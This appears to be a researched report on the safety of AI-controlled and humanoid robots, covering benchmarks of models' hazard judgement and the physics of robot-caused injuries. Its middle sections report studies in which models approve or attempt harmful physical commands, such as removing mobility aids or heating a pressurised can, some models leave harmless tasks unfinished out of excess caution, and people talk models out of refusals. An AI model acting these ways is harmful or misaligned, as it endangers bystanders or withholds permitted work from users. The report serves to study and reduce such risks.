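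GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likeliest injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were worse at judging actions, where the top models scored 74% on an action's effect and 66% on how severe the danger would be afterwards. They also did worse with video, which is closer to what a robot sees, with a gap from text of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last moment at which a robot could still prevent the injury by 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 1.2 m.

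Models did surprisingly badly at keeping to the limits of the robot's own body. The test paired 164 images with stated constraints. In one, each arm could carry 10 kg, and the robot had to use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg and could not lift anything heavier. The model had to point to the objects the robot could handle, and its answer counted as a violation if any point landed on a forbidden object.

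The best model pointed to something forbidden in 38.6% of images, and the worst did so in 75%. The shape and type of the gripper caused the most violations, about 26% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 20% of GPT-5's. In one example, the gripper was a simple clamp that was not allowed to lift anything that would rotate out of its grasp, and all three leading models chose an unsafe place to hold the object.

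These answers were about computer-generated pictures, so the percentages do not measure how often a robot would drop something. A payload limit also partly enforces itself, because an arm that can carry only 10 kg cannot pick up a 20 kg pot of soup. It can still lift one side of the pot and tip the soup over someone.

Jindal's team trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 additional examples, which taught it to list the objects in a picture and check each one against the rule before answering. The model's violation rate fell below that of every other model the team tested, and its written reasoning became about half as long.

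Google reports further progress since then. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) claim that this newer model keeps to physical constraints better than its predecessor and other leading models, and that it halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. IT Brief UK links Google's description of ER 2 as its safest robotics model to ASIMOV-2.0. Google ran these tests itself, and its announcement shows the comparison in a chart without giving violation rates in the text. Google DeepMind (2026) has also introduced a benchmark that tests whether models directing a robot's movement software refuse unsafe actions and ask a person for help when they are unsure.

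AI models may be improving most slowly on the tasks that most need judgement. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 had the lowest overall risk rate, at 9.02%, and a rate of 3.43% for planning safe paths. But most models did worse on social norms and on following safety procedures than on protecting equipment and surroundings. An ordinary path planner can avoid obstacles without judgement, but it cannot detect when someone would object to what the robot is doing.

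### Approving harmful commands

A model that recognises a danger may still approve the action. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would approve harmful commands for a robot. The team was from King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham, and the *International Journal of Social Robotics* later published the paper.

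The harmful tasks drew on research and FBI reports about abuse that involves technology, such as stalking with hidden trackers. The settings were everyday situations, such as helping an older adult at home. The models had to rate how acceptable and feasible each task was.

*Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (King's College London, 2025) reports that every model tested approved at least one command that could result in serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on these aids compare having them taken away to having a leg broken. Several models rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife, or to photograph someone in the shower without consent.

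A model failed if it rated any harmful task as acceptable or feasible, or any impossible task as feasible. The researchers compare this to an aircraft's first test flights, when a single failure of a critical part stops the programme until engineers fix it. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to release a robot but poor for comparing models, because almost any model would fail a long enough test. For example, a model that wrongly approves 1% of harmful commands has a 63% chance of failing a test with 100 of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). The feasibility criterion is also debatable. A robot can brandish a knife, so a model that calls this feasible but unacceptable has given a reasonable answer.

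The models are also far behind those of late 2026. The study's discrimination tests used a 2022 version of GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B from 2023, both of which work only with text. Researchers now let models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 control robot arms directly from camera images. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would approve a harmful command.

### When the model controls the arm

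Newer models still often fail to refuse hazardous tasks when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five such tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but 19% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot from camera images, choosing where its grippers should go. In 612 such trials on a real robot, six of the models refused 18% of the time.

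The refusals did not match the danger. Models refused most often when told to stab a baby doll, which would hurt nobody, and hardly ever when told to heat the pressurised can, which could explode. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for four of the tasks. Four of six models refused to stab the doll in most trials, but none refused any other task more than 5% of the time. Sun's team found no mention of pressure, explosion or fire in the 174 runs they looked at in which models complied with the burner instruction. The same models mention these dangers when people ask them in text.

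In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) put GPT-6 Astra in control of a small robot arm and gave it harmful instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials. When Grover then showed it the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times, and it accepted all 15 harmless instructions. Grover attributes the difference to the control program, which prompts the model only for its next movement and lets it give up only when a goal is impossible to achieve. Asking the model at the start whether it would carry out the instruction might have prevented all the harmful attempts, although Grover tested this question only on recorded images, not in a running robot.

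Alt's results are more encouraging for some models. Across eleven tasks, six models chose the hazardous action in 14% of cases when Alt asked them in chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. But the increase came entirely from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the hazardous action in more than 10% of cases.

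GPT-6 Astra's strong performance here is surprising because it attempted every harmful task in Grover's trials. Alt's robot had ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour" and a command for speaking to the operator, whereas Grover's program made the model choose joint positions and gave it no proper way to object. The design of the control program may matter as much as the choice of model, but neither study tested this directly, and their tasks also differed.

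Models can also be too cautious. When controlling a robot arm, the two GPT models left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, often because they stopped to ask where to dispose of a harmless liquid. A model with better judgement would find a safe way to do the job, such as putting a knife on a clear strip of worktop. When Alt made a safe alternative available, Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 53% of runs, but the GPT models did so in only 16%. People can also talk a safety-trained model out of a refusal, and Alt found that this happened about twice as often in robot control as in chat.

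### Why alignment for chatbots is not enough

Alignment research tries to make AI models act according to human values, and most of it has concerned chatbots. In a 2026 paper in *Science Robotics*, Alexander Robey, George Pappas and colleagues argue that this work does not carry over to robots. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they reason that a chatbot can treat some requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, as dangerous everywhere, while a robot has to notice when its surroundings make a reasonable request dangerous. Pappas gives the example of hot water, which a robot may pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A robot's mistakes may also be impossible to undo.

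The later experiments with burners and toy boxes support this argument, although Grover's trials suggest that part of the problem lies in the control program.

Robey's team proposes giving the model clearer written rules, checking for safety at several stages between the instruction and the movement, and training the model on data that show which actions are safe in which circumstances.

Supporters of AI judgement do not usually want to rely on it alone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* presents semantic, physical and operational safety as separate layers, each of which can stop a hazard from becoming an accident. Lindahl (2025) reports that the King's College and Carnegie Mellon researchers also warn that a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot. If force limits handle collisions, even a model that misses one semantic hazard in ten is useful,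 because force limits alone would miss all such hazards.

Supporters also expect the model's judgement to improve, and a maker can send a better model to every robot it has already sold. The same update may also make the robot more skilful, which can be a risk, since eleven of Grover's 15 trials ended without harm only because the arm was too clumsy to finish the task. Supporters can answer that a fixed body will not improve at all. An arm that can put a knife in a toy box today will still be able to do so in ten years.

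## Which injuries a weak robot can still cause

The case for weak robots is that low weight, low top speed and low maximum force at the hand should limit the harm a robot can do, whatever its software commands. They limit some injuries much better than others. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that even a robot that looks soft can harm people through high speed, inertia, narrow or pointed shapes, energy stored in springs, gravity or aggressive control. A weaker motor reduces some of these dangers, but not those from gravity or a sharp knife.

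### Blows to the head

The best evidence on blows comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which began crash-testing its robots in 2007. *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, describes tests of DLR's lightweight arm at a standard automobile crash-test facility. The arm, which weighs 14 kg and had an effective mass of about 4 kg in the tests, struck a crash-test dummy at 0.2 to 2 m/s.

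The team's main measure was the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), the car-safety score introduced earlier. If a(t) is the acceleration of the head in units of g, its formula is

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 },

where the integral runs from t₁ to t₂, and the maximum is over all intervals up to a set length, here 36 milliseconds. An acceleration of 50 g for 5 milliseconds scores 0.005 × 50^2.5, or about 88. At 100 g for the same time, the score is 500.

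In a simulated blow at 2 m/s, the arm scored 28.8, far below the 700 to 1,000 that car-safety rules allow. A volunteer then let the arm hit his chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s and his head at up to 1.5 m/s, and Haddadin and colleagues observed no injury.

They then tested three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg on a simplified model of a dummy's head. The two heavier robots produced similar head-injury scores at the same speed, despite a tenfold difference in weight. At 2 m/s, the highest probability of a serious head injury was about 0.15%. The heaviest robot scored 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s.

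Speed has such a large effect because a faster blow accelerates the head more but lasts about as long. The score should therefore grow with speed to the power of 2.5, which predicts a 1.84-fold increase between 2.9 and 3.7 m/s. The measured scores rose 1.82-fold.

Mass matters less because the head moves away when it is hit. In the simple model that ISO also uses for its contact limits, a robot of effective mass m_R exerts √(m_R / (m_R + m_H)) times as much force on a head of mass m_H as an infinitely heavy robot would at the same speed. Haddadin's team calculated that an effective mass of 17 kg is enough to produce 90% of the maximum force, which implies a head of about 4 kg. They compare being hit by an extremely heavy robot at 2 m/s to walking into a wall at that speed.

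A designer who wants to protect the head by reducing the arm's weight therefore has to make the arm very light. With the 100:1 gear, the coffee arm has an effective mass of 4.7 kg and exerts 73% of the maximum force. With the 10:1 gear, it has an effective mass of 0.7 kg and exerts 39%. Halving the arm's speed halves the force with either gear.

HIC measures the risk of severe head injury, so a robot moving at 2 m/s can have a score that a car engineer would consider excellent and still break bones in a person's face. Haddadin and colleagues take 660 N as the force that breaks the upper jaw, with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m. With these figures in the model, a very heavy robot would break the jaw at about 1.0 m/s, the coffee arm with the 100:1 gear at 1.4 m/s and the version with the 10:1 gear at 2.7 m/s. The team chose cautious values, and its estimates may overstate the risk by a factor of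 about two. The values also vary between people, and the team warns against applying them to children or older adults.

The tests also covered only moderate speeds. 1X says NEO's hands can reach 8 m/s. At that speed, a hand would score 32 times as high as it would at 2 m/s.

Padding reduced the force of impact, but softer joints made no difference to the scores. In simulations, the lightweight arm scored 28.8 at each of three joint stiffnesses. A blow to the head lasts only 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the arm's gearboxes and torque sensors already flex enough to separate the motor from the limb for that long. Making the joints softer still would protect the robot's gears more than the person. It could also add a hazard, because a springy joint can store energy and then swing the limb faster than the motor could.

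### Clamping

When a head is held against a wall or table, its mass drops out of the formula, as it does for a trapped chest. The peak force is then v√(m_R K), where K is the stiffness of the bone, so it keeps growing with the robot's mass. The table below compares free and trapped heads for impacts to the upper jaw at 2 m/s. The figures for a free head come from the simple model above, and those for a trapped head come from the team's simulations, in which each robot braked as hard as it could after contact.

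| Robot's weight | Effective mass | Force on the jaw, head free | Force on the jaw, head trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 4 kg | 0.9 kN | 1.2 kN |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 1.1 kN | 2.2 kN |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 1.2 kN | 5.1 kN |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 1.3 kN | 23.6 kN |

The force on a trapped head rises about twentyfold from the lightest robot to the heaviest, compared with about 40% for a free head. All four robots would break a trapped jaw at 2 m/s. At 1 m/s, the lightest would exert 0.6 kN, just below the fracture limit. It was also the only one that would not break the forehead, a much stronger bone, at 2 m/s. Simulated injuries to a trapped chest also worsened with the robot's mass, and the team concludes that a heavy robot could kill.

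A light body protects people much better against clamping than against free blows, and clamping may be the more common accident. Haddadin and colleagues cite a 2004 report by the United Auto Workers, an American trade union, in which most robot injuries involved a trapped body part.

The arm may also trap someone while it is hardly moving. The sustained force then depends on the motors, but a weak motor can still push very hard when the arm is almost straight. Suppose the coffee arm has two links, each 0.25 m long, and a motor at the elbow that produces 20 N m. If each link makes an angle θ with the line from shoulder to hand, the arm pushes along that line with a force of

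F = τ / (L sin θ),

where τ is the elbow torque and L is the length of a link. With the elbow bent at a right angle, θ is 45° and the force is 113 N. With the elbow 10° short of straight, θ is 5° and the force is 918 N, enough to break the jaw. People use the same effect when they push a stuck car with nearly straight legs.

The earlier figure of 40 N for this arm applies to a sideways push at full reach. Tests that measure the force at a weak robot's hand therefore have to cover many postures, including nearly straight ones.

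Haddadin's team calculated that DLR's lightweight arm could break a trapped jaw if contact began as much as 27 cm before the arm was fully straight. Collision detection that reacted at 10% of the maximum joint torque reduced this distance to about 2 cm. With a 2% threshold, simulated contact forces stayed below the fracture limit.

A mechanical end stop would achieve something similar without software. A stop that kept the coffee arm's elbow at least 20° from straight would limit the motor's push along that line to 461 N and shorten the arm's 50 cm reach by less than 1 cm. The team likewise considers keeping the lightweight arm out of these postures a minor loss.

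### Knives, edges and hot drinks

The DLR researchers next fitted the lightweight arm with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, scissors, a steak knife and a screwdriver, according to RobAid's *Are robots with knives around humans a good idea*. The targets were a block of silicone, a dead pig's leg and the study leader's own arm, according to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*. *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) analyses the wounds such tools can cause.

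In one test, a robot pushed a kitchen knife into silicone at 0.25 m/s, the speed that ISO then recommended for robots working beside people. With no collision detection, the blade went in 35 mm and the force reached 220 N.

The arm's speed contributed very little to this. With an effective mass of 4 kg, the arm had only about 0.13 J of kinetic energy. If the force rose steadily to 220 N, driving the blade in took ½ × 220 N × 0.035 m, or about 3.9 J. The motors therefore supplied nearly all of the energy after contact, and weaker motors would have made a shallower cut. If depth is proportional to force, an arm that can push with only 40 N would still drive the blade in by about 6 mm. Flesh does not behave exactly like silicone, but that is more than twice the thickness of the skin on the back of a human hand, which is about 2.3 mm.

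Collision detection works better against stabbing than against blows because soft material stops a blade slowly. At 0.25 m/s, a knife takes at least 140 milliseconds to go in 35 mm, while a blow to the head lasts 6 to 10 milliseconds. *Evaluation of Collision Detection and Reaction for a Human-Friendly Robot*, an earlier paper by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), reports that detection performed well on biological tissue, even with sharp tools.

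How much contact detection helps depends on the arm's speed. Suppose the controller detects the contact at 10 N, which corresponds to a depth of 1.6 mm in the silicone, and the arm then continues at full speed for 20 milliseconds before it stops. At 0.25 m/s, the cut would be about 7 mm deep instead of 35 mm. Some of the stabbing tests without detection were run at 0.64 m/s, according to *Are you still doubting collaborative robots safety*, a blog post from the gripper maker Robotiq. At that speed, the blade would go in about 14 mm with the same controller. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that a robot holding a knife needs a speed limit as well as a quick reaction.

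A robot arm can also cut someone without holding a tool. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) struck the front feet of dead pigs, which stood in for human hands, with metal edges 1,080 times. One pendulum represented the robot, with an effective mass of about 1.4 to 9.5 kg and a speed of 1 to 2 m/s. A second pendulum carried the pig's foot and could swing away, as a person's arm would. All the impacts were glancing, at 45° or 70° to the skin.

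The tests caused 107 skin cuts, 50 abrasions and seven tendon injuries. About 19% of the collisions at 70° caused one of these injuries, compared with 11% at 45°. For each shape, the team estimated how much energy a robot could have before it broke the skin.

| Shape (unsharpened aluminium) | Energy threshold, glancing blow to a free hand |
|---|---|
| Edge | 0.78 J |
| Sheet, 1.6 mm thick | 1.10 J |
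| Wedge | 2.68 J |

These thresholds are approximate. They leave out the lowest 5% of injuries, and the edge sometimes cut the skin even at the gentlest setting tested. Pig skin is also tough, so human hands may tolerate less.

Kirschner's team took data on blows straight into the skin and on trapped hands from two earlier studies. The injury thresholds were all below 1 J, and the lowest was about 0.05 J. The coffee arm with the 10:1 gear has 0.35 J at 1 m/s, seven times the lowest threshold, so even a very light arm can cut a finger if it has an exposed metal edge. The contact limits in ISO 10218-2 do not cover this case because they come from tests with blunt objects. Rounding the edge is cheap and works regardless of the software, but the maker of an arm can only round the edges of the arm itself.

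A weak robot can also injure people with what it carries. A limit on the arm's force does not limit the sharpness, temperature or toxicity of the object in its gripper. 300 g of coffee at 90 °C gives off about 63,000 J of heat as it cools to 40 °C, while the arm that carries it has at most a few joules of kinetic energy. To limit such injuries physically, the designer has to restrict what the gripper can pick up, or put a lid on the cup.

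### Falls

When a standing robot falls, the energy comes from gravity, not the motors, so weak motors don't reduce it. If an 80 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.9 m, the fall releases 80 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 706 J. The 30 kg NEO has about 29 J of kinetic energy at a walk, roughly one twenty-fourth as much.

In the human cadaver tests that Haddadin and colleagues summarise, heads that hit the ground with less than 50 J usually did not fracture. Between 100 and 200 J, fractures became complicated. If the robot fell on a person, only part of its 706 J would go into the person's head, but even a small part could be enough to fracture the skull.

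A fall can also combine a fast blow with clamping. The top of a rigid 1.8 m body that tips over about its feet reaches roughly 7.3 m/s (√(3 × 9.81 × 1.8)) just before it lands, about twice the highest speed in the DLR tests with industrial robots. Someone lying on the floor could not move away from the blow, and the robot could then rest on them with a weight of up to 785 N.

Cutting the power, the traditional way to make a robot safe, can cause this accident. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power, a rigid 1.8 m body that leans by 2° takes about 1.6 seconds to reach the floor, and a robot whose knees buckle may come down in half a second. If someone presses the emergency stop because the robot has grabbed a colleague's sleeve, the robot may fall on the colleague. In the *Wall Street Journal* article that Mint republished, Michele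 Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you".

Leaving the power on is also risky, because the fault that made someone press the button may be in the system that moves the legs, so neither cutting the power nor leaving it on is safe in every emergency.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made Baxter, argued in a 2025 essay that people should stay at least 3 m away from full-size walking robots. Besides falls, he is concerned that a robot that stumbles puts a lot of energy into its legs very quickly to recover its balance, and a leg could strike someone nearby even if the robot stays upright. He warns that this danger grows quickly with size, as it did for the scaled-up Sprout. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its kinetic energy at a given speed by eight and the energy of a fall by sixteen,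 so a small humanoid's good safety record is weak evidence that a large one is safe.

### How makers try to make falls safer

Neura's 4NE1 collapses onto itself if it cannot recover its balance. This releases as much energy as a topple if the centre of mass drops equally far, but it endangers fewer people. A 1.8 m robot that may topple in any direction could hit people within a circle of about 10 m², while one that folds up within half a metre of its feet could hit people only within an area of less than 1 m². The robot can only fold up if enough of its joints still respond. Neura's founder gave an unresponsive knee as an example of a fault that would trigger the collapse, but a stiff knee could also prevent it.

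In September 2026, Agility introduced Digit 5, a robot that detects people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or lowering itself into a seated position, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. According to Agility's chief technology officer, the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.

An 80 kg robot that lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.45 m halves the energy of a possible fall to 353 J. If it also rests stably on the floor, the controller can cut the power without making the robot fall. The robot still has to detect people early enough. If it takes two seconds to sit down, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. The company's promotional video shows the robot kneeling as someone comes round a corner, where early detection is hardest. Digit 5 can also lift 50 lb (23 kg)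 repeatedly, and dropping that load from 1.2 m would add about 270 J.

Other companies avoid legs. Dexmate, a San Francisco Bay Area start-up, builds robots with long arms on wheeled bases and puts the battery and electronics in the base. Its co-founder told the *Journal* that the robot "will not fall". This is a physical limit, because the robot stays upright with the power off. But a wheeled robot can still tip over if it reaches too far with a heavy load. An 80 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.3 m inside the edge of its base starts to tip when it holds a 30 kg load 0.8 m beyond that edge.

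A lighter two-legged body reduces the danger of a fall but does not remove it. Sprout releases about 120 J in a fall and NEO about 250 J, by the estimates given earlier, and either could badly hurt a toddler.

### Standards and reported incidents

ISO's planned standard for robots that can lose their balance, ISO 25785-1, will cover "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots, meaning those that must keep correcting their balance. These include robots on two or four legs and balancing robots on wheels. The working group chose this definition because companies could not agree on what counts as a humanoid. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, gave these details at the industry event Humanoid TechCon, according to ZDNet Korea.

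ISO approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule, so publication should come around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Franklin said the group was trying not to overlap with existing standards, including ISO 13482 for service robots. Because the new standard is for industrial robots, it will probably not directly cover household humanoids such as NEO, although their makers may borrow from it.

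There is still little public evidence of humanoids injuring people. The *Journal* reported two mishaps in 2026. A humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China, and another danced uncontrollably at a restaurant. The article mentions no injury in either case, and humanoid makers told the newspaper they knew of nobody their robots had seriously hurt or killed.

That is only partly reassuring, because makers have an interest in the answer and many humanoids still work away from the public. A fairly small robot can also deliver this kind of kick. A robot foot with an effective mass of 2 kg moving at 3 m/s has 9 J of kinetic energy, more than five times the 1.6 J limit in ISO's figures for a brief blow to an adult's chest.

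The table below lists the physical limits and restraints that reduce each type of injury, and the danger that remains.

| Injury | What reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Blow to a head that can move | Low top speed, padding, an effective mass well below 4 kg | Broken facial bones at 1 to 3 m/s, depending on the arm's mass |
| Blow to a trapped head or chest | Low effective mass, low top speed, padding | Even a 14 kg arm can break a jaw at 2 m/s |
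| Slow squeezing | Weak motors, joints that people can push back, an end stop that keeps the elbow bent | Very high force when the arm is nearly straight, unless a stop prevents it |
| Cuts from the robot's own body | Rounded edges, few gaps, low mass and speed | Damage or added parts can expose a new edge |
| Stabs and cuts from a tool | Weak motors, a gripper that cannot hold the tool | A sharp blade needs little force |
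| Burns from hot or corrosive liquids | A lid, a gripper that cannot hold open containers | The arm's own strength and speed hardly matter |
| Falls onto a person | Low weight, low height, a wide and heavy base | Over 100 J even for a 1.07 m, 23 kg humanoid |

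## What useful work is lost when a robot is made weaker

Low weight, low top speed and weak motors make injuries less severe, but they also reduce the work a robot can do. Critics object that a robot weak enough to be safe would be too weak to be worth buying. Whether they are right depends on the job and which abilities the designer gives up.

### Payload and pressing force

Suppose a shop wants a robot to hold a 15 kg box 0.6 m in front of its shoulder. The torque needed for the box is

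τ = mgr = 15 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 88 N m,

where m is the mass of the box, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the horizontal distance from the shoulder. If the arm is a uniform 4 kg rod of the same length, holding it up takes another 12 N m (4 × 9.81 × 0.3). The shoulder therefore has to supply about 100 N m.

When the arm is empty, it can press on a person with the torque it would otherwise use to lift a load. The force is greater nearer the shoulder, and greater when the arm pushes down, because its weight adds to the force.

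| Distance of the contact from the shoulder | Force pressing up | Force pressing down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 147 N | 186 N |
| 0.3 m | 294 N | 373 N |
| 0.2 m | 441 N | 559 N |

Every figure in the table exceeds the 140 N that ISO allows for sustained contact with the chest. The motor produces torque in the same way whether the arm is holding a box or pressing on a person, so no choice of motor can allow one and prevent the other. To keep the downward force within 140 N at 0.2 m, the designer would have to limit the shoulder to about 16 N m. Holding up the arm itself would take nearly 12 N m of that, and the payload would fall from 15 kg to less than 0.8 kg.

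The designer can recover part of this loss without a stronger motor. If a spring or counterweight carries the arm's own weight, all of the 28 N m that the 140 N limit allows at the shoulder can go to lifting the load, and the payload rises to 4.8 kg. If the shape of the robot's body also keeps people from getting trapped within 0.4 m of the shoulder, the payload doubles to 9.5 kg, which is still well short of 15 kg.

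Limiting the motor's power reduces payload less than limiting its torque, because a low-power motor can still lift a heavy load slowly. With enough gearing, an 80 W motor, the largest that Japan exempts from its fencing rule, could lift the box and the arm at up to 0.48 m/s (ignoring friction).

### Speed and reach

A weaker motor also slows the arm down, though less than one might expect. If the hand accelerates for half of a movement and brakes for the other half, a distance d takes a time of

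t = 2√(d/a),

where a is the acceleration. Moving 0.6 m sideways takes 0.49 seconds at 10 m/s² and 0.98 seconds at 2.5 m/s². With a quarter of the force, the arm therefore takes twice as long, and its highest kinetic energy falls to a quarter. Somebody waiting for coffee would hardly notice the extra half-second, but it could halve the output of an arm that packs boxes all day.

Weakening a robot slows upward movements more than others, because only the torque left over after supporting the arm and its load can accelerate them upward. A small cut in strength can therefore make these movements much slower.

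Lengthening an arm also reduces the load it can hold. If the designer extends the 4 kg arm from 0.6 m to 0.9 m without making it thinner, the arm weighs 6 kg, and the same shoulder can hold only 8.3 kg at the arm's end. Agility Robotics' *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* (2026), an article by the company's co-founder Jonathan Hurst, points out that larger machines are proportionally weaker, which is why ants can lift many times their own weight and elephants cannot jump. A small robot like Sprout is therefore stronger for its weight, but it can't reach a high shelf.

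### Precision

A spring in a joint makes the hand sag under a load. The spring described earlier has a stiffness of 200 N m per radian, so a 1 kg object at the end of the 0.5 m coffee arm twists the joint by about 0.025 radians and lowers the hand by 12 mm. The controller can measure the twist and raise the arm to compensate.

It is harder to compensate for the wobble. An arm on a spring swings at a natural frequency of

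f = (1/2π)√(k/I),

where k is the stiffness of the spring and I is the moment of inertia of the arm and its load. For the 2 kg coffee arm holding 1 kg, this is about 3.5 swings per second. The motor has to wind or unwind the spring before it can move the hand, so it struggles to correct errors much faster than that. The robot must either move smoothly enough to avoid starting a wobble or wait for it to die down.

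A spring 100 times stiffer would reduce the sag to 0.12 mm and raise the frequency to 35 swings per second, but it would protect people less in a collision.

### Running time

Batteries are heavy, so a lighter robot usually runs for less time. According to MeteoWeb's *Robot, Tesla svela a Shanghai il nuovo Optimus che parla e lavora* (2026), the third generation of Tesla's Optimus weighs 57 kg and runs for about eight hours on a 2.3 kWh battery. At a typical 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would weigh about 11.5 kg, a fifth of the robot's weight. Halving the battery would reduce the energy of a fall by only about a tenth, but would cut the running time to little more than four hours.

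A robot that could run for eight hours would already be unusual. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, says in Taylor's *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* (2026) that many robots can run for only minutes.

Low gear ratios soften a blow, but they make the arm use more energy to hold something still. When holding the same load, the coffee arm wastes ten times as much power with ten motors and a 10:1 gear as with one motor and a 100:1 gear, because each of the ten motors gives off as much heat as the single one.

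Some ways of making a robot lighter do not make it weaker. Friedrich (2026), in *AI can’t outrun a humanoid’s hardware*, explains that a robot with a 48-volt supply needs a quarter of the current of a 12-volt one for the same power, so its wiring can be thinner, or can lose a sixteenth as much energy if its resistance stays the same. Friedrich is an executive at a company that sells chips for such systems, but these figures follow from basic physics.

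### Baxter

Baxter is the best-known attempt to sell a compliant robot to factories. Rethink Robotics, the Boston company that Rodney Brooks co-founded, introduced it in 2012 for about $22,000. It had two arms with springs in the joints, and workers could teach it a task by taking hold of an arm and moving it.

Each of Baxter's arms could carry about 2.2 kg, and Rethink gave their accuracy as about 5 mm. The UR5, a rival arm without Baxter's springs, made by the Danish company Universal Robots, could carry 5 kg and return to the same position within 0.1 mm. The two precision figures aren't directly comparable, because accuracy is how close the hand gets to a commanded position, while repeatability is how closely it returns to a position it has already visited, and most arms are better at the second. Even so, Baxter was a poor choice for placing a metal part in a tight fixture and was better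 suited to packing boxes, where a few millimetres rarely matter.

In 2015 Rethink introduced Sawyer, a one-armed robot with a payload of 4 kg and a stated repeatability of 0.1 mm. The company closed in October 2018. According to press reports at the time, its sales had fallen short of expectations, it was running out of money, and a planned acquisition had collapsed. The German Hahn Group then bought its patents and trademarks and went on selling Sawyer.

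Baxter shows that compliance can reduce precision, but it is weak evidence that factories will not buy compliant robots. Many people have supposed that Rethink failed because factories wanted more precise robots than its springs allowed. The success of Universal Robots, which had sold about 25,000 arms by the time Rethink closed, fits that explanation. But Rethink's Sawyer also had elastic joints, and its published repeatability matched that of Universal Robots' UR5, so imprecision alone can't easily explain the closure. Universal Robots also had a head start of several years, and Rethink may have had to use cheaper parts to keep Baxter's price low, which would have added errors unrelated to the springs.

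### How compliance can make a robot more capable

People thread needles and crack eggs with arms that give way when pushed. Human arms cannot repeat a path to within a tenth of a millimetre, as a factory robot can, but much household work depends on using the right amount of force.

A spring slows an arm's free movement, but stiff robots have to work slowly when they are in contact with objects. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Pulkit Agrawal of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely only at low speed. According to the article, this is part of the reason Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, moves nimbly in open space but very slowly when it grasps car parts.

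Compliance has also helped robots learn to walk. Engineers now train walking robots largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in simulation. The program still makes mistakes when it first controls a real robot, and the robot stumbles. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that people had tried this method long before, but that robots with conventional motors broke when the program failed.

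When a robot's foot hits the ground unexpectedly, the impact pushes the motor backwards. With a high gear ratio, the motor's large reflected inertia resists this motion, and the gear teeth take the shock. The electric actuators Kim developed for the Cheetah robots have low gear ratios, so the motor can turn and the gears aren't damaged. They also have little friction, so the motor's current gives a good measure of the force on the leg. Designers can then leave out separate force sensors, which makes the robot simpler and cheaper.

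These actuators show that a robot can do more when its joints yield when pushed, but this isn't evidence that making it weaker would help. The Cheetah robots could run and jump because their motors were powerful.

Hurst argues that an AI model can act on the world only through the friction, inertia and compliance of the robot's joints, so better software cannot make up for the wrong hardware. For large joints, he favours gears that turn backwards when a person pushes on the joint. Fingers need high gear ratios to produce enough force in a small space, so he wants springs and tendons in them. Hurst works at Agility Robotics and owns shares in it, so he has an interest in persuading readers that hardware will not become a cheap commodity.

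Soft parts also wear out. Hurst expects owners to replace a robot's tendons regularly, like the soles of shoes. Lambert reports that Tesla has a similar problem with Optimus, whose fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and still survive constant use.

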